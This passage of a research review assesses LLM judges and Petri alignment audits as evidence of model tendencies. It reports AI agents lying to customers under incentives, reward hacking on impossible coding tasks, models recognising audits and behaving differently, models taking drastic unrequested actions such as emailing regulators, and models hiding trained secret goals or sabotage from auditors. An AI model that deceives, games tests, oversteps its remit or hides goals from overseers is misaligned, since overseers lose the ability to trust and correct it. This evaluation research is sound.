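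These results weaken the evidence from benchmark agreement, but they don't show that judges rely on surface features. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench is well above 67.4%, so it can't all come from the features these programs used. The character strings also carry some meaning, and the programs did much worse when trained on one label set and tested on another. Longer answers may be better, or people may like length for its own sake, and the researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

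*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program given only the text of a rubric, without the answer being graded, predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable on an easy criterion that nearly every answer meets, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. But having many easy criteria can make overall agreement look high.

### How far the overclaiming result reaches

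The R of 0.319 comes from seven small or low-cost judges tested on English-language claims. Stronger judges may notice more. The claims cover four domains, but the paper doesn't name them, so it's hard to tell how varied the claims were. R also depends partly on the grading scale, because a judge may lower its grade slightly after an edit without changing its verdict.

Judges may track other properties more easily. In *Judging the Judges*, every judge strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Comparing two answers side by side is easier than grading a claim, but the result suggests that judges can detect some important changes. A missing ending is easier to notice than a missing "may", because the sentence is still fluent and complete without that word.

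The overclaiming result matters most for verdicts that depend on how firmly a text commits to a claim. In the MASK honesty test, for example, the judge has to distinguish an assertion from a report of what some people say. Nobody has shown that MASK's judge misses this distinction, and its pipeline agreed with human labels on most of a small sample. One could check directly by editing how firmly some of the graded replies commit to a claim and seeing whether the verdicts change. The same method could work for deception or sycophancy if people can agree on which small edits change the property.

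### Several criteria or one general impression

A judge often gives separate scores for qualities such as correctness and style. If these scores measure different things, an edit that damages only the style should lower only the style score. Separate scores add little information if they all reflect one general impression.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined this question on Arena-Hard. In a single reply, each of four judge models compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted an equation to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. Any variation the equation couldn't predict came either from something outside the rubric or from a way of combining the criteria that the equation didn't capture.

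The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 71% with reasoning and 87% to 90% without. These are older judges, and the range is too wide to give a general figure for judge models.

Some unexplained variation is legitimate. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so correctness might count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem. An equation with the same weights for every question would miss this. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" when they couldn't extract a verdict, which could add noise for judges that often broke the format. Neither explanation seems likely to account for an unexplained share as large as 90%.

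They also found that scores on different criteria were closely related, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. They take this as a sign that judges can't tell the criteria apart. But a better model's answers are usually more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores would be correlated. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but kept the ranking of the models. That ranking may be sound, but a claim that one model is better specifically on style would need more evidence.

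Converting the verdicts into a Bradley-Terry ranking made the unexplained variation almost disappear. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. Part of the change comes from averaging over 500 prompts. The ranking can still be stable because it reflects a general impression, whatever criteria the rubric names.

#### Comparing judges with trained examiners

Examiners have the same problem, known as *halo*, in which an overall impression tends to influence marks on separate criteria, as when a well-argued essay gets a generous mark for grammar. Raw correlations between marks can't reveal it, because students who argue well often write grammatically too. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each rater's severity and each criterion's difficulty. Any correlation left between a rater's marks on different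 criteria is a sign of halo.

The first comparison seemed to show more halo in judges, with an average leftover correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained examiners. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the examiners had marked English essays on different ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark the examiners' essays on the examiners' criteria:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two examiners |
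|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In each set, no judge showed more halo than the examiner with the higher figure. Most judges appeared to show less than either examiner. Sunkavalli doesn't conclude that judges are better, because the measure is very sensitive to how it is calculated. The same examiners' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison after seeing the first result, and regards the question as unresolved. There is no clear evidence that judges show more halo than trained people, who also show some.

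Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce the problem. The judge's input then contains no scores for earlier criteria, but each essay needs five calls instead of one. In a test of six cheaper judges on the Portuguese essays, separate calls cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

Separate calls can't fix criteria that already overlap. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) checks a rubric for missing important content, irrelevant content and near-duplicate criteria. It also mixes in plausible criteria that don't belong, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field, to see whether the rubric's own criteria score clearly higher. A model judge does some of this checking, so people still need to confirm that the judge can tell the criteria apart.

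## From scored transcripts to claims about a model's tendencies

Readers can easily take Petri's scores for traits such as deception and sycophancy as measurements of the target's character. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and says the tool has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An audit starts from a *seed*, a short description of a situation to test. One example in *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of Petri, is a seed about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. An *auditor* model invents the user, writes the target model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and plays the user's side of the conversation. If the target uses a tool, the auditor also writes the results, such as the emails returned by a search of a company's email. When the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation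 back and try something else.

In the first public test, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and called the evaluation "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It considered individual transcripts of bad behaviour informative whatever the averages were, and recommended reading transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which gives 1,086 scores for each target. Anthropic still treats the scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Meridian Labs recommends that researchers who need to measure one behaviour reproducibly also look at a separate tool, Petri Bloom.

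Petri's makers therefore claim that it finds transcripts worth reading and helps to compare models. "This model tends to deceive users" is a stronger claim, because it also covers conversations that no auditor staged. Supporting it requires scenarios that represent the situations it covers, scores that depend on deception rather than wording, and results that hold when the auditor, the judge or the setting changes.

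### Which situations the scenarios cover

The choice of seeds can affect comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. Suppose model X deceives users in 40% of sales scenarios and 10% of medical ones, while model Y deceives them in 20% of both. If half the seeds are about sales and the rest are medical, X scores 25% and Y scores 20%. If only a fifth are about sales, X scores 16% and Y still scores 20%, so Y looks worse. Relative scores avoid this problem only if one model is worse than the other in most kinds of scenario.

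In Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, changing a single detail of the scenario could greatly change the result. The target worked as an agent in a fictional company on a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and some of the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing. Whether the target reported it depended heavily on how much freedom to act the system prompt gave and on whether the company's leaders were involved. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average whistleblowing score was about 0.25 in the original scenario, which encouraged the target to act independently, and under 0.05 without that encouragement.

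Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, a high whistleblowing score would be poor evidence of concern for the public.

Scenarios taken from real conversations are more plausible, but they aren't necessarily representative. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had shown the behaviour they wanted to study, such as endorsing a delusion, and 86.2% of the original replies showed delusion-related behaviour. When GPT-4o, which had written at least 64% of the originals, replied to the same messages again, 50.3% of its replies did.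 The researchers expected a drop because they had picked the worst conversations. A rate estimated from transcripts that an audit surfaced would be too high for the same reason.

A model's behavior can also change as a conversation gets longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A Petri audit has at most 30 turns by default, so its scores may not reflect how a model behaves after weeks of conversation.

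### When the behaviour is rare

Many behaviours that auditors look for are rare, and even a fairly accurate judge will then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 contain the behaviour and the judge flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. In total it flags 575 transcripts, or 5.75%, and 86% of those flags are false.

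This judge is still useful for finding transcripts that show the behaviour. Of the 575 it flagged, 80 are real cases, or about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample. But 5.75% is a very poor estimate of a 1% rate, and the judge would still flag 5% of transcripts from a target that never showed the behaviour.

Comparisons between targets are unreliable for the same reason. If a second target shows the behaviour twice as often, in 2% of transcripts, the judge flags 6.5% of them. If the second target instead has the same 1% rate as the first but writes in a way that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.94, the judge flags 6.7%. This one-point drop in specificity could therefore be mistaken for more than a doubling of the behaviour.

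Correcting for the judge's errors takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within half a percentage point, researchers would need about 7,300 transcripts known to be free of the behaviour. To collect 50 real cases for estimating sensitivity, they would have to label about 5,000 random transcripts. A stricter cut-off may help more. If it lowered sensitivity to 0.5 but raised specificity to 0.999, the judge would flag about 60 of the 10,000 transcripts, and about 50 of those would contain the behaviour.

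Using an auditor to provoke a behaviour makes it more common in the transcripts, so a smaller share of flags are false. But the resulting rate is how often the behaviour appears under pressure from that auditor, and the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

### What averaging can fix

A tendency is a pattern over many responses, so a judge that is unreliable on single transcripts might still measure it well when its scores are averaged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides data on this. Each of the 25 models gave 100 responses to everyday requests, and three judge models rated the responses on five traits. People rated 300 of the responses, about 12 per model, on the same traits.

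The correlation between judges' and people's ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When ratings of the same responses were averaged for each model, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. The table compares the correlations for model averages with the intraclass correlation for single responses, a related measure that Contreras gives for all five traits.

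| Trait | What a high rating means | Single responses | Model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | 0.12 | 0.38 |

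These figures probably make the judges look slightly better than they are, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of judge ratings. The correlation for deference could also be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant with 25 models.

Human and judge ratings agree better when averaged over many responses per model, because averaging reduces the noise in both. Suppose a trait varies across models with a variance of 1, and each rating by a person or a judge contains independent noise with a variance of 4. For single responses, the expected correlation between human and judge ratings is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. Averaging 12 responses per model divides the noise variance by 12, which raises the correlation to 1 / (1 + 4/12) = 0.75.

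Suppose the judge also gives a bonus to models that write long answers. Every response from a given model gets about the same bonus, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the bonus is unrelated to the trait and has a variance of 1 across models, the correlation with people's ratings can never exceed 1 / √2, or about 0.71, however many responses the judge rates. If people gave the same bonus, the two sets of averages would eventually agree perfectly, even though half of the variation in both would come from length.

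Contreras found signs of such a bias. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The ratings were supposed to measure unrequested elaboration, so the judges seem to have relied too much on length.

#### Asking the model about itself

A questionnaire would be an easier way to measure a trait. Contreras had each model rate 300 statements about its own behaviour 30 times. The answers were consistent, with a reliability of at least 0.93 for every trait, but their correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour averaged only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

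For responsiveness, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models might conclude that it worked. The difference is weak evidence that the judges and the self-descriptions share a bias, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five traits. But the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings were still correlated after adjusting for length and formatting, so the usual adjustments might not catch such a bias.

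In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also found that models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour poorly. Models often agreed that one should think before acting, yet recommended impulsive actions to users. For each of the 2,262 scenarios, the judge only had to identify which of two opposite courses of action the model had recommended, which is easier than rating a trait. The judge matched the researchers' own labels on all 100 responses they checked, so its error rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

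This narrower task makes the scores easier to trust but limits what can be concluded from them. Because the prompt required models to commit to one course of action, the scores measure which advice a model gives when it has to choose. They don't measure how often it would present both options without that requirement.

### Changing the judge or the auditor

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), tests whether customer-service agents lie when the truth would cost their company money. The agent first answers a neutral question about what the company owes the customer, and only the cases it answers correctly count. It then deals with a simulated customer under private instructions that favour the company but never mention lying. The judge, GPT-5.1, must quote any false claim, and ordinary code counts a lie only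 if the quotation matches something the agent wrote.

Across the 18 models the researchers tested, the rate of lying ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 52–54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rate varied with how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. When the researchers instructed the agent to lie, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate with distrustful customers rose from 9% to 88%, so a model's willingness to lie on request is weak evidence of whether it lies unprompted.

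A third version removed the conflict between company and customer to give a baseline for rare lies and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 1.6% both with and without the conflict, which is one conversation in 64 at each level of trust. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the incentive made this model lie.

To see whether the results depended on using GPT-5.1 as the judge, the researchers had four other judges grade the stored conversations of three target models. The main comparisons held with every judge, with agents lying more when told to and their lies succeeding more often with trusting customers. But the measured rate of lying changed by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the judge, and by as much as 20 points in one case. With GPT-5.4-mini as judge, the estimated share of lies that the customer detected changed by an average of 27 points. A small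 part of the variation came from software that recorded "no lie" whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a badly formatted reply.

The comparisons that held were between very different rates. Across all 18 models, telling the agent to lie raised the average rate from about 25% to 69%, a difference too large for a 7-point shift to reverse. Such a shift could easily reverse the order of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rates were 6 points apart with distrustful customers. Three targets are too few to show whether the ranking of all 18 models would hold.

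The measured rate of lying also depends on what counts as a lie. Among the 15 models with stored conversations, the average rate was 21.9% when the models were not instructed to lie. It falls to 14.7% if lies count only in conversations where the agent never told the customer about the option they were entitled to.

#### What the auditor knows

Re-grading stored transcripts can't show how much a score depends on the auditor, because the auditor's actions in those transcripts are already fixed. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran new Petri audits with the same targets and judges but changed what the auditor could read beforehand. They looked for several behaviours, including *reward hacking*, which here means a coding agent using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

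For one auditor-target pair, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. For another pair, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on. The three judges agreed moderately well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75), so judging errors probably don't explain such large changes.

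The transcripts seem to have mattered less than the explanation that came with them. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of the increase, perhaps because the abstract describes the kind of task that tends to lead a model to cheat. Each score reflects how much cheating the auditor could bring out with the information it had about where to look, so neither is the rate at which the model cheats for ordinary users.

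Using the same auditor for every target makes comparisons fairer, but it may not be enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, giving it the codebase lowered the sycophancy scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and raised those of Grok 4.5. These results are tentative because each group had only 20 audits, but they suggest that the auditor's materials could change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

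### Targets that recognise a test

If a target recognises an audit, it may behave better than it would with real users. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make audits harder to recognise by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together these changes reduced Claude models' evaluation-awareness scores by a median of 47.3%. But the researchers had worked mainly from cases in which the target stated that it was being tested, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

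*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on such remarks. A judge model sees one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and must pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the audit. A rate of 50% would mean the judge can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

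They applied it to 50 audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to fix code that could not pass its tests, without altering the tests. The win rate was 4.6% for standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Even at the higher rate, the judge identified the audit about two times in three.

The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, perhaps because recognising the test had made little difference to its behaviour. But as Kissane and colleagues point out, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, and these audits were not realistic enough to test that.

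Realism is harder to achieve when the stakes are higher. A scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it looked like a test, however convincing the details were. The win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Sonnet 4.5 also labelled some real conversations as tests, especially when users made harmful requests. An unrealistic audit may therefore be less misleading than its win rate suggests, because a model that also treats real emergencies as tests may behave the same way in both.

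#### When realism changes the scenario

Newer models seem to be good at spotting audits. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of each target model pick the real transcript. They then tried to improve the audits by having another copy criticise the auditor's planned actions before the target saw them.

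| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, with criticism | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The criticism also made the audits longer, more gradual and less blatant, so the results don't establish that three of these models had been hiding bad behaviour from the standard audits. Sonnet 4.6 refused the openly harmful requests that standard audits often made, but went along more often when the revised audits hid the harm in routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer created the situations that led to those steps.

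Anthropic saw a similar effect with Petri 2.0. Several targets took less unprompted action in the more realistic audits, probably because the opportunities to act came later and were easier to miss. To measure the effect of recognizing a test, researchers would have to keep the scenario the same and change only whether the target treats it as a test.

Even when a target can't recognise a test, training it toward a judge's score weakens that score as evidence of a tendency.

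### Models with a known hidden trait

No one has a verified list of an ordinary model's tendencies, but researchers can test an audit by training a known trait into a model and checking whether the audit finds it. In 2025, Anthropic did this with three auditing agents. The one most like Petri held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 90%. The agent also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to review.

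The second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers described to it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent investigated a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. It identified the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings.

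These rates affect how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 70% of such problems, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

If it finds only 13%, as the single investigator did with the secret goal, the chance falls from 20% to just 18%.

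Researchers can also compare models that differ in a known way. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran Petri on ordinary models and on versions with their safety behaviour removed. For the combinations of judge and auditor that the researchers considered reliable, a randomly chosen score for concerning behaviour from a modified model would be higher than one from an ordinary model more than 99% of the time. Differences between targets also accounted for most of the variation in scores, and the judge and auditor contributed little.

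This is good evidence that the score responds to a large difference in safety. It is much weaker evidence that the score can detect a smaller difference, such as one between two leading models that both refuse most harmful requests.

Planted traits may also be easier to find than natural ones. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a test in January 2026 found that pre-deployment auditing can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that quietly sabotaged its work would be harder to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in real models. Researchers choose a planted behaviour in advance, while a natural one may appear only in unusual circumstances that nobody thought to write into a seed. An audit could therefore find most planted behaviours and still miss most natural ones.
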